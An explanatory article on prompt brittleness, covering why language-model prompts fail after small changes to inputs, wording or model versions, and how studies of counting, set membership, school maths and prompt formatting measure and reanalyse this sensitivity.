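# Prompt brittleness: why prompts fail on nearly identical tasks, and how to test and debug them

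## What it means for a prompt to be brittle

A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives to a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, to make it do a task. A prompt is brittle if it tends to work better or worse after changes that its user expected not to matter. For example, a company's prompt may sort complaints correctly for months, then go wrong because a colleague reworded one heading. Usually no error message appears, and the wrong answers are as fluent as the earlier correct ones.

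### Prompts, templates and inputs

Many prompts are needed only once. For example, someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax letter, dislikes the first reply, asks again and gets a good one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, point out that such a prompt succeeds as soon as it produces one satisfactory response. A software developer's prompt, however, must work in many situations that the developer has not seen.

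A prompt of that second sort usually starts as a template, a fixed text with a slot for the input, the material that changes from case to case. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives the example of a one-line instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by a slot for the tweet. Software puts each tweet in the slot in turn and sends the resulting text to the model each time. Strictly, the prompt is the whole text that reaches the model, template and input together, though people who write templates mostly call them prompts too.

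Real templates often have several slots. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), a study of templates in working applications, finds that slots most often hold the main material, such as a report or a piece of code, or short settings, such as a language or a user name. Other slots hold the end user's question or background such as the earlier conversation. The fixed part can also be long. It may include few-shot examples, which are worked examples that show the model what the writer wants, and it may tell the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, which is called chain of thought.

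*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt program as a prompt that accepts variable inputs and runs inside software. One example takes a meeting transcript and an attendee's name, and returns that person's tasks and deadlines. The term excludes a single conversation in which a developer uses a model to solve a single problem. The distinction matters for reliability because a person in a conversation reads the answer and can ask again, while a prompt program may process thousands of transcripts without anyone checking the results against the meetings.

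### Three kinds of change

In an input change, the template stays the same but the input changes slightly. For example, *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) reports that a prompt for counting the items in a list works better or worse depending on what the items are, such as cities or chemicals.

A wording change alters the phrasing or format of a prompt but keeps the task and the case the same. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) shows GPT-3.5, now an old model, putting a question into a different category after the researchers added an article to one category's definition. The research literature calls this effect prompt sensitivity.

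A setting change keeps the prompt the same but changes the model version, the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents, or the tools available to the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results, because the new model takes some instructions literally that the older ones interpreted loosely or skipped.

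A failure after such a change counts as brittleness only if the change should not have mattered. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, offers a workable test for changes of wording. A change preserves meaning if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. The project applies this test to variations, which are versions of a prompt or input that a tester alters to see whether the result holds. The same edit can pass the test for one task and fail it for another. For example, misspelling a word in a complaint does not change what the complaint is about, but misspelling a word in a text for proofreading changes the correct answer.

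Input changes need a looser standard, because the correct answer can change with the input. If two invoices have different totals, the prompt should return the right total for each.

Whether a change should have mattered also depends on what the user wanted, which the prompt may not make clear. Yang and colleagues discuss a travel adviser built on a language model, and one requirement they consider is a visa reminder for international trips only. If the destination changes from a domestic city to a foreign one, the reply correctly gains a paragraph about visas. But if the template never mentions visas, the reminder may appear for one foreign trip and not for the next. Yang and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that the prompt omits an essential requirement, so several inconsistent behaviours are all valid readings of it. Neither reply breaks a written rule, but the prompt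 is brittle for a developer who was counting on the reminder, because the application works only some of the time.

The most arguable cases of brittleness come from new model versions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, notes that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make an assumption. That may well be an improvement for a person at a keyboard, but it stops an overnight job when nobody is there to answer. For some prompts, it is surely right to say that the new model has behaved better and the old prompt was at fault all along. These cases still count as brittleness here, because the definition depends on the expectations of the person whose prompt worked before the upgrade.

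### Chance, accuracy and graders

A single changed answer is weak evidence of brittleness, because the same prompt can give different answers on two runs. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature setting, so lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens.

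In a worked example from the database company Neo4j, the next word has a 66.5% chance of being "spaceman" and a 9.0% chance of being "friend" at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the chances are 86.7% and 1.6%, and at temperature 2 they are 50.6% and 18.6%. A higher temperature makes unlikely words appear more often, but the words keep the same ranking from most to least likely.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully remove chance. The model should then always take the top-scoring token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Many current models also do not offer the option. OpenAI's guide tells developers to remove the temperature setting when they use GPT-6 with reasoning, and the tutorial site Real Python reports that Anthropic's models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0.

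Anyone who edits a prompt and sees a right answer turn wrong should check whether the old version would also have failed on a second run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, calls each attempt at a task a trial, and Anthropic runs several trials per task because results vary between runs.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right over many inputs, many trials or both. The difference between two accuracies is measured in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 72% is 8 points, even though the number of right answers drops by a tenth. The spread of a set of variations is the difference between the best accuracy and the worst. If five rewordings of a prompt have accuracies from 61% to 83%, the spread is 22 points.

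All of these numbers depend on a grader, which marks each answer right or wrong. The grader can be a text match, a program, a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. Anthropic describes text matching as fast, cheap and easy to debug, but prone to reject valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. A careless match for "40", for example, will reject "forty dollars". LLM judges handle free text better, but they can give different marks on different runs, and someone has to check them against human graders. Human graders are the standard for both text matching and LLM judges, but they are slow and expensive.

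A bad grader can make a sound prompt look brittle. If rewording the prompt leads the model to write "forty dollars" where it used to write "40", a strict text match will record a drop in accuracy even though every amount is correct. A grader can also fail an answer that is better than the expected one. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

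### Why a wrong answer is hard to trace

In conventional software, a specification describes what the program should do, and code implements it. A bug is a mismatch between the two. A programmer can run the code step by step, watch the values change, and often narrow the fault down to a single line.

A prompt is both the requirements and the implementation, as Liang and colleagues point out. If the writer forgot a requirement, it is missing from both, and there may be no other document that would expose the gap. Developers also can't pause halfway through a prompt to see which instruction has just taken effect. One developer they interviewed missed having breakpoints, which let a programmer halt an ordinary program and inspect it, and said, "There's no such mechanism for prompts."

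A wrong answer alone is little help in working out why a prompt failed. The same answer can come from an ambiguous word in the prompt, two instructions that conflict only in rare cases, a few-shot example that resembles the input too closely, or an unlucky draw of tokens.

Moving to a newer model can cause problems with or without an error message. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), code that sets the temperature can get an error from Claude Haiku 5.5, so the developer learns that something is wrong and roughly where to look. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a change that produces no error. The model has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Requests that leave it out now run at medium, whereas the previous model, Claude Opus 5, ran them at high. These requests still succeed, so if the answers get worse, no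 message links the decline to the new default.

Sometimes the developer cannot see the prompt text that changed. In an example from Errica and colleagues, the software library Instructor builds part of the prompt from labels and descriptions in the developer's code. The developer edits what looks like a comment on a label, the library passes the new text to the model, and the classification changes. The researchers observe that developers in this position don't know the cause and may give up on the tool.

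Fixing a prompt runs into the same difficulty because every fix is itself a wording change. It may correct the case the developer is looking at but break another that used to work, and this new failure will also be silent.

### The refund emails: an invented example

Suppose that an online shop wants to automate its refunds. The shop, its customers and its prompt are all invented. The template has eight instructions, followed by a slot for a customer's email:

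1. Read the customer's email below.
2. Find the order number and the items the customer is returning.
3. Use the price the customer paid, not the list price.
4. Leave out shipping unless an item arrived damaged.
5. Never refund more than the customer paid.
6. If anything in the email is unclear, point it out.
7. Keep a polite tone.
8. Reply with one refund amount, as a number.

A payment program takes the reply and sends the customer that amount. It can read a number and nothing else.

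The shop tries the template on emails about one order, and it works. When a customer is returning a $40 kettle, the model replies with 40. The template also works when the email is long, the customer is angry, or the order number comes at the end. Then a customer writes to return a $40 kettle from one order and a $25 lamp from another. The shop wants to make a single payment for the total, so the correct reply is 65. The model sometimes replies with 65, but it often replies with a sentence about the two orders, which the payment program rejects.

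This is an input change, because the template is the same and the case is slightly different. The correct amount is different too, but the shop expected the prompt to handle a second order as easily as a longer email. The prompt is therefore brittle for this shop, though a shop that preferred to have an employee look at such emails might be happy with the sentence.

The model sometimes answers 65, so it can do the sum. But the shop could rerun the prompt once, get 65, and conclude that the problem had gone away. The unwanted sentence doesn't show which instruction led to it, if any single one did.

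## Evidence: the same prompt on nearly identical tasks

Counting is a good test of input changes because the answer depends only on the number of items, not on what they are. In January 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues released WhatCounts, a set of counting questions that share one short template. Each prompt gives a list and then asks a question such as "How many cities are above?", with the noun changed to match the list. The items are separated by vertical bars, none appears twice, and every item counts toward the answer.

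### Counting cities and counting chemicals

The lists contain six kinds of item: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's full names, phone numbers and emojis. For each kind, the researchers drew 20 lists in each of four length ranges, with up to 650 items in the longest. They tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and accepted only the exact count. For a model m, they define the semantic gap as

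gap(m) = max Acc(m, e) − min Acc(m, e)

where e runs over the six kinds of item and Acc(m, e) is the model's accuracy on lists of that kind. In other words, it is a spread across kinds of item instead of across rewordings. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, first for the basic template and then for two altered versions.

| Model | Basic template | Separator named | Items tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
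| o3 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Only o3 showed the study's headline variation of over 40%. The smaller gaps between best and worst scores may not mean much. Even if a model handled all six kinds equally well, its best score would exceed its worst, because scores vary by chance from one batch of lists to the next. With 80 lists per kind and an accuracy near 50%, where this variation is largest, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 points. That is enough to explain the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, but not for o3, and probably not for Claude Sonnet 4.

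The researchers then looked for simpler explanations, such as text length. A chemical name takes about 41 tokens on average and a city about 3, so a list of 100 chemicals is much longer than a list of 100 cities. When every kind of list had the same number of tokens, all four models still had gaps above 25 points, so text length does not fully explain the gaps. But this control is flawed because a text of 10,000 tokens holds more than 2,000 cities and only about 240 chemicals, so the lists now differed in how much there was to count. Comparing the kinds of item gives better evidence. Emojis are the shortest kind but were surprisingly hard, while the models did well with phone numbers, which are more than twice as long.

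The models' trouble usually seems to lie in keeping the tally rather than in telling where one item ends and the next begins. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the gaps barely changed when the prompt named the vertical bar or when XML tags marked the start and end of each item. For DeepSeek-V3, however, the tags removed most of the gap, so finding the items may well have been its main difficulty. The researchers also asked the models to copy the list and add the tags themselves, and every model except o3 did this better than it counted.

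Another control tested whether the gap is semantic. The researchers shuffled the tokens inside each item, which turned the names into gibberish but left the number of tokens the same. Accuracy changed a good deal, and they took this as a sign that meaning matters. But the change could also have come from the confusing task of counting cities in a list of gibberish. When the prompt also named the separator, shuffling made little difference, and the researchers conclude in the appendix that the models respond to typical patterns of tokens more than to meaning. (Claude Sonnet 4 is missing from this control because Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.) So "semantic" is probably too strong a word for the gap, although the practical problem is the same for someone who uses the template on both cities and chemicals.

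Raising o3's reasoning effort left its accuracy about the same, and its gap tended to widen. The researchers also gave three of the models a Python tool, which can count a list in one line of code. Accuracy rose, but the gap also widened. For every model, more than half of the wrong answers were multiples of ten, as if the model had estimated.

A model's weak spots can also change with further training. The researchers compared versions of an older model, Tulu 2 13B, whose final round of training used different data, none of it about counting. One version counted phone numbers correctly 30% of the time, up from 20%, while its accuracy on addresses fell from 16% to 9%. Some of this may be luck, since the test used so few lists. Still, that version's score on a standard maths test moved by only 1.1 points, so a developer checking only that score would have missed these changes.

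### The same set in a different order

An even simpler question is whether a word is in a list of three or four. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, put this question to seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) more than 60 million times. They used 22 small sets, listed each one in every order, and combined them with 2,880 templates, some in English and some in Python code. The models always took the highest-scoring token, so random sampling can't explain the mistakes. The models also had to answer in one word, so they couldn't write out any reasoning.

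Accuracy was high. Llama-3.2-3B scored 94.7% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 99.9%, with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-24B and Phi-3.5-MoE between 98.5% and 99.5%. On so many questions, that still leaves roughly 800,000 wrong answers, and many of them sit right next to a correct one. For example:

- Does the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contain "East"? Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly.
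- Does the set (Hearts, Spades, Clubs) contain "East"? Llama-3.3-70B answered incorrectly.

The versions of each question differ only in the order of two card suits. The model got at least one version wrong for a few percent of questions, a share clearly higher than its overall error rate. A tester who tries only one order will therefore miss many of the questions that a model can get wrong.

Whether the words are related also matters. When the correct answer was no, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes 1.5% of the time if the missing word belonged with the others, as Spades belongs with the other suits, and 0.6% of the time if it came from a different set. Five of the seven models tended to show this pattern, while the two 70B Llama models showed no real difference. But with one family of English templates, all seven models tended to make fewer errors on sets of related words than on sets of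 unrelated ones.

### The dispute over school maths

The best-known evidence about input changes comes from maths problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple, started from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. These problems may have been in the models' training data, so a high score could partly reflect memorisation. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. They tested 25 models on these 5,000 variants and found that accuracy usually fell. For example, it dropped by 11.6 points for Microsoft's small phi-2 and by 3.7 for Google's Gemma 2 27B. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns and not really reasoning.

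GSM-Symbolic also reports that accuracy fell by up to 65% when an irrelevant remark was added to some problems. This is weaker evidence of brittleness than it sounds, because a reader can fairly assume that a detail in a maths problem is there for a reason.

All 25 models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the argument about them applies to anyone who tests a prompt on variations. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the comparison on 20 of the models, all open-weight with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and found a statistically significant change in only 8.

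They object that the 5,000 questions provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent questions would. Fifty variants of one problem share the same structure, and a model that can't handle that structure will fail most of them, so they are closer to one observation than to fifty. The baseline accuracy comes from only the 100 original problems, so each answer changes it by one percentage point. If a few of those answers had been different, much of the drop could have disappeared.

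To allow for this, they fitted an equation that gives each problem its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u(problem)

Here "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, u(problem) is how easy or hard that problem is for the model, and b is the effect of being a variant. They then refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time on 100 problems drawn at random from the 100, with repeats allowed. If b is negative in nearly every draw, the fall does not depend on a few particular problems, but it might if b is often positive.

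The eight models that passed were phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, Mathstral 7B and Llama 3 8B. But twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce about one false positive even if there is no real effect. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only phi-2 still passed.

The results don't show that the other 19 models were robust, because a test on 100 problems can easily miss a real drop of five points. Even Llama 3 8B Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not statistically significant. Of all 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. Such a result would be extremely unlikely if each model were as likely to improve as to decline. However, all the models were tested on the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would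 have scored lower on the variants.

Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which made the originals easier in one respect. The 2024 study had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but the share of numbers below one cut-off size differs by 12 percentage points between the two sets. When Długosz and colleagues added a rough measure of the digits in each question to their equation, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

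In the rerun, phi-2 fell from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants, by far the largest drop. The researchers then asked it to write a short Python function for each problem and ran the function to get the answer. With this method, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Apparently, it could set up the problems but was failing at the arithmetic.

Długosz and colleagues argue that a slip in arithmetic is not a failure of reasoning, which is a good argument against the original conclusion. It matters much less to someone maintaining a prompt, because a template that adds up small invoices correctly but goes wrong when the amounts have more digits is brittle whatever the cause. Small, older models still did several points worse on new versions of familiar problems. The evidence is too thin to prove this for most of the models individually, and it does not show that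 they couldn't reason.

### New stories with the same sums

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem with larger numbers by changing the story and keeping the calculation. A problem about a spreading plague might become one about a spreading rumour, with the same answer. Language models wrote the new versions, sometimes from the original question and sometimes from the worked solution alone, and human reviewers checked every one. The Oracle team tested 14 models or settings: Grok 3, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, three versions of Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite), o3, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at two reasoning settings each. Each answered every question at least five times.

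The study's summary reports an average drop of about 28%, but that figure covers only new stories built on problems that other researchers had already altered, and only after the strictest version of a filter. At that setting, the filter removes every variant that three other models all solved, so each remaining question is one that at least one of them got wrong. Without the filter, new stories based directly on GSM8K lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and the drop was significant for 11 of the 14 models. With the strictest filter, the same set shrank from 685 questions to 111, and the drop grew to 12.0 points. The 2.3-point drop is the better guide to what happens when an ordinary problem is given a different story.

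Singh and colleagues also read through problems where models reliably solved one version and mostly failed another. They found several cues that tend to go with the failures:

| What changed in the problem | Typical mistake |
|---|---|
| A remainder appears as a percentage instead of an amount | The model loses the condition in the last step |
| Dollars and cents appear together | It rescales an amount, for example treating $1,200 as $12.00 |
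| One quantity depends on another, as in "twice the previous interval" | It starts or stops doubling at the wrong point |
| The situation shifts slightly | It solves a more familiar problem, for example by counting spoons already used for cooking as available for the table |
| Nothing obvious | It adds steps that the problem doesn't need |

The researchers don't count these mistakes, so the table lists things to try but doesn't show how common each mistake is. They report that some errors recurred identically at temperature 0, which makes random sampling an unlikely cause.

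One pair involves a percentage. In the version that models usually solve, Arjun takes $1,100 to a store, buys 4 packs of crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1.00 each, and has $11 left, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In the harder version, Priya buys 4 fruit baskets at 25 cents each and some vegetable baskets at 100 cents each. She "spent $1100" and gets 1% of her money back as change. The expected answer is again 1,088.

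The second version is harder, but it also has a different literal meaning. If Priya spent $1,100, that amount excludes her change, so she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets. A model that gives this answer is marked wrong. Human reviewers still approved the problem, which shows how easily a rewrite can change the meaning.

A second pair is a more convincing example of failure. The original problem mixes 20 litres of grape drink, two-fifths of it water, with peach drink that is four-sixths water. Spilling 6 of the 15 litres of peach drink leaves 9, so the mixture contains 14 litres of water. In the new version the peach drink is 60% water, so the answer should be 13.4. Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14, and part of its working used two-thirds for the peach drink, which appears only in the original. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the original. They found this variant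 while removing faulty ones, because its correct answer no longer matched the official one. An automatic grader that expected the old answer would have marked 14 as correct.

Their review also found broken questions in GSM-Symbolic. In one, Andre catches 6 cod and the task is to work out what they will all sell for, but only the weights of the first, second and last fish are given. The question can't be answered without the other three weights. Faulty variants like this lower a model's score but reveal little about the model.

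Outside maths the results are mixed. Singh and colleagues applied their method to three other collections and tested Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on a 2022 set of puzzles about schedules. On a 2024 logic test, it hardly changed for Llama 4 Scout and rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models improved by about 3 points on a 2025 set of questions about tables. The researchers suggest that older material is more likely to be in the training data. That is plausible, but the three collections differ in much more than age.

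### Writing code instead of reasoning

If arithmetic causes some of the failures, letting a computer do the arithmetic should help, as it did for phi-2. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested this on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. It compared three methods, in which the model used chain of thought, wrote a single program for each problem, or wrote code one step at a time and saw the result of each step.

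| Method | Original | Altered | Drop (points) | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

The last two columns are more useful than the drop. With chain of thought, 18 problems (1.8%) went from right to wrong when the names and numbers changed, and 5 went from wrong to right, so 23 results changed even though the net fall was only 13. The single program had the most changes in both directions. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will underestimate how many cases changed.

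Chain of thought did slightly better, but the difference between the methods was not significant (p = 0.096). The 1,000 pairs come from only 100 original problems, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, and the objection that Długosz and colleagues raise applies here too. On one problem about corn and cannoli, both coding methods failed 9 of the 11 altered versions, while chain of thought failed 2. That problem could account for over a quarter of the cases that broke under the single program. Kutakh thinks that a program carries out a misreading exactly, whereas reasoning in words leaves room to recover. This fits the corn problem, but the overall results are not enough to confirm it.

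The answer key is wrong on at least one problem. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, and her flowers grow 12 inches wide and need 1.5 feet between them. She already owns 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. All three methods answered about $162, while the key has $342, and Kutakh attributes the failure to the model misunderstanding the problem. But 45 plants, each 1 foot wide, and the 44 gaps between them fill the bed exactly, so Pat needs 28 more plants, which cost $168. The model's answer is one plant short, as if the last plant also needed a gap after it. The key's answer is much further off and matches the result of dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the plants.

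### Whether better models are less brittle

The effect has shrunk in school maths. The 20 small models that Długosz and colleagues tested lost an average of 5.3 points when the names and numbers changed. The 14 newer models and settings in Singh and colleagues' study lost 2.4 points on GSM-Symbolic, and the loss was significant for half of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points with chain of thought.

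The trend is uneven. At medium reasoning, GPT-5 lost 1.3 points on GSM-Symbolic, and its successor GPT-5.1 lost 5.2. A small drop in accuracy can also be a large relative increase in the errors that someone has to find and correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 21 wrong answers per thousand to 34, an increase of about 60%.

WhatCounts found the opposite pattern. The models that counted best had the widest gaps, which Ríos-García and colleagues call surprising. The two findings may not conflict. A model gets every version of an easy task right and every version of a hopeless one wrong, so large gaps appear only on tasks in between. Grade-school maths is now easy for strong models, but counting hundreds of items without a tool is still hard, so a better counter has more room for a gap. It is safer to expect brittleness wherever a task is close to the limit of what a model can do than to conclude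 from only four models that progress makes models more brittle.

Model size alone does not determine the score either. On set membership, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B both scored 99.5%, though the larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters.

A strong model can also pass a set of cases that other models fail. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can apply eligibility rules that have chains of exceptions. With one generic prompt, the same seven cases failed in every independent run, so rerunning the prompt would not have helped. GPT-5.4 got every case in the benchmark right. *Confidently Wrong* cautions that this does not guarantee the same accuracy on all possible inputs, and a perfect score on a fixed list of cases is weak evidence about similar cases. None of these studies covers a model released in the second half of 2026, so they don't show how much of the effect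 remains in the newest models.

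## Evidence: the same task in different words

Any difference in accuracy after a wording change must come from the model's response to the new wording, from chance, or from the grader. Researchers disagree mainly about how much comes from the grader.

### Prompt formats in 2023

The best-known figure on prompt sensitivity is a 76-percentage-point difference in accuracy between equivalent formats of one prompt. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found it with LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model now several generations old. They kept the words of each prompt the same and changed its layout, such as the capitals in labels like "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the line breaks, and the numbering of options. Each of the 53 tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, and each prompt contained one or five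 few-shot examples.

In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to sort short passages by whether they dealt with stereotypes about gender, profession, race or religion. It was right 4.3% of the time when the prompt had a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% of the time when a space replaced each colon. Random guessing would get about 25%, so with the colons the model was probably choosing one uncommon category for nearly every passage.

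Most gaps were far smaller. Across models and tasks, the median spread over ten random formats was 7.5 points. In a search through 320 formats for the best and the worst, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Adding formats to a search can widen the spread but never narrow it, so the maximum is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary edit.

The researchers also changed one element at a time, such as a single separator. Accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when they scored the model on whichever allowed answer it assigned the highest probability. That share more than doubled, to 24%, when they instead checked whether the model's written reply began with the expected answer.

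No format was best for every model. If LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the result by at least as much. The effects of successive edits were also hard to predict. When a format was edited twice in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the accuracies were randomly ordered.

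### One character between the examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates few-shot examples. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. The table gives the spread across the 30 characters, in points.

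| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, scoring 78.6% with the @ sign and 33.0% with a question mark. Without the question mark and the colon, its spread would have been 17.6 points. Gemma's spread on CommonsenseQA depends even more on one character. It scored between 79% and 81.4% with 29 of the 30 characters, and 65% with the question mark.

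The question mark is also a doubtful test of brittleness. It came right after each example's answer, so it could suggest that the answer was uncertain, and few people would separate examples this way. The other 29 characters are better evidence, and they still produced double-digit spreads on MMLU for all five models.

A good separator for one model can be a bad one for another. The exclamation mark gave the best MMLU score for three of the four open-weight models, but the third-worst for GPT-4o.

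### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues tested more kinds of change on newer models. In the October 2026 version of their study, they applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The changes fall into four families:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, delete common words such as "of", or split and merge words.
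- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrasing replaces words, rearranges sentences, or lets GPT-4o reword the question freely.

Some of these changes could easily damage a question, so the researchers had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the riskiest ones. It found only five that had lost something essential. Human experts also marked some of the examples and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of them.

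The next table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change in each family, averaged over the six tests. These prompts contained no few-shot examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
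| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline drop of about 21% comes from padding tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Putting quotation marks around the text lowered the model's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. The same change lowered accuracy by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 points for GPT-5.

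Word-level changes lower the scores of every model, including the strongest. Typos lower Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Claude's larger loss in the table comes from extra spaces. But the default setting puts typos in about half the words, far more than most customers would make, so these figures overstate the effect of ordinary carelessness.

The two commercial models differed more clearly under paraphrasing. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points, while GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7, depending on the kind of paraphrase. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply at its usual settings.

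The paraphrases themselves also may not have caused GPT-5's losses. Ten different changes, from adding a persona to putting spaces around punctuation, each lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. Such similar losses suggest a common cause, which the study does not identify. The loss also varied greatly from test to test, and resampling the six tests gave an uncertainty interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for paraphrasing.

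These changes can also affect which model looks best. A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a single swap between neighbours, which lowers the rank correlation only from 1 (an identical order) to 0.94. Without few-shot examples, most changes gave average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, equivalent to roughly two or three swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks disrupted the order more, with averages of 0.67 and 0.63.

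Each version of each question ran only once, so some of these swaps will be due to chance, especially between models with nearly equal scores. Someone choosing between two such models should still compare them in more than one format.

### Synonyms and rewritten instructions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from changing individual words. They tested 23 models at temperature 0 and used Llama-3.3-70B to write two variations of each question. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive.

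On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement by 1.6. The effect of synonyms was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract understanding of grammar.

The 7.7-point figure is probably too high, because some of the synonyms changed the meaning. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the established name of Maslow's theory, so even a student who knew it well might hesitate over the new version. A wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". Llama made these replacements even though the researchers had told it to preserve technical terms.

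This also complicates the finding that larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Larger models have probably learned more technical terms, so removing those terms could lower their accuracy more. Small models may also have had little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would get with four options, and fell by only 0.9 points.

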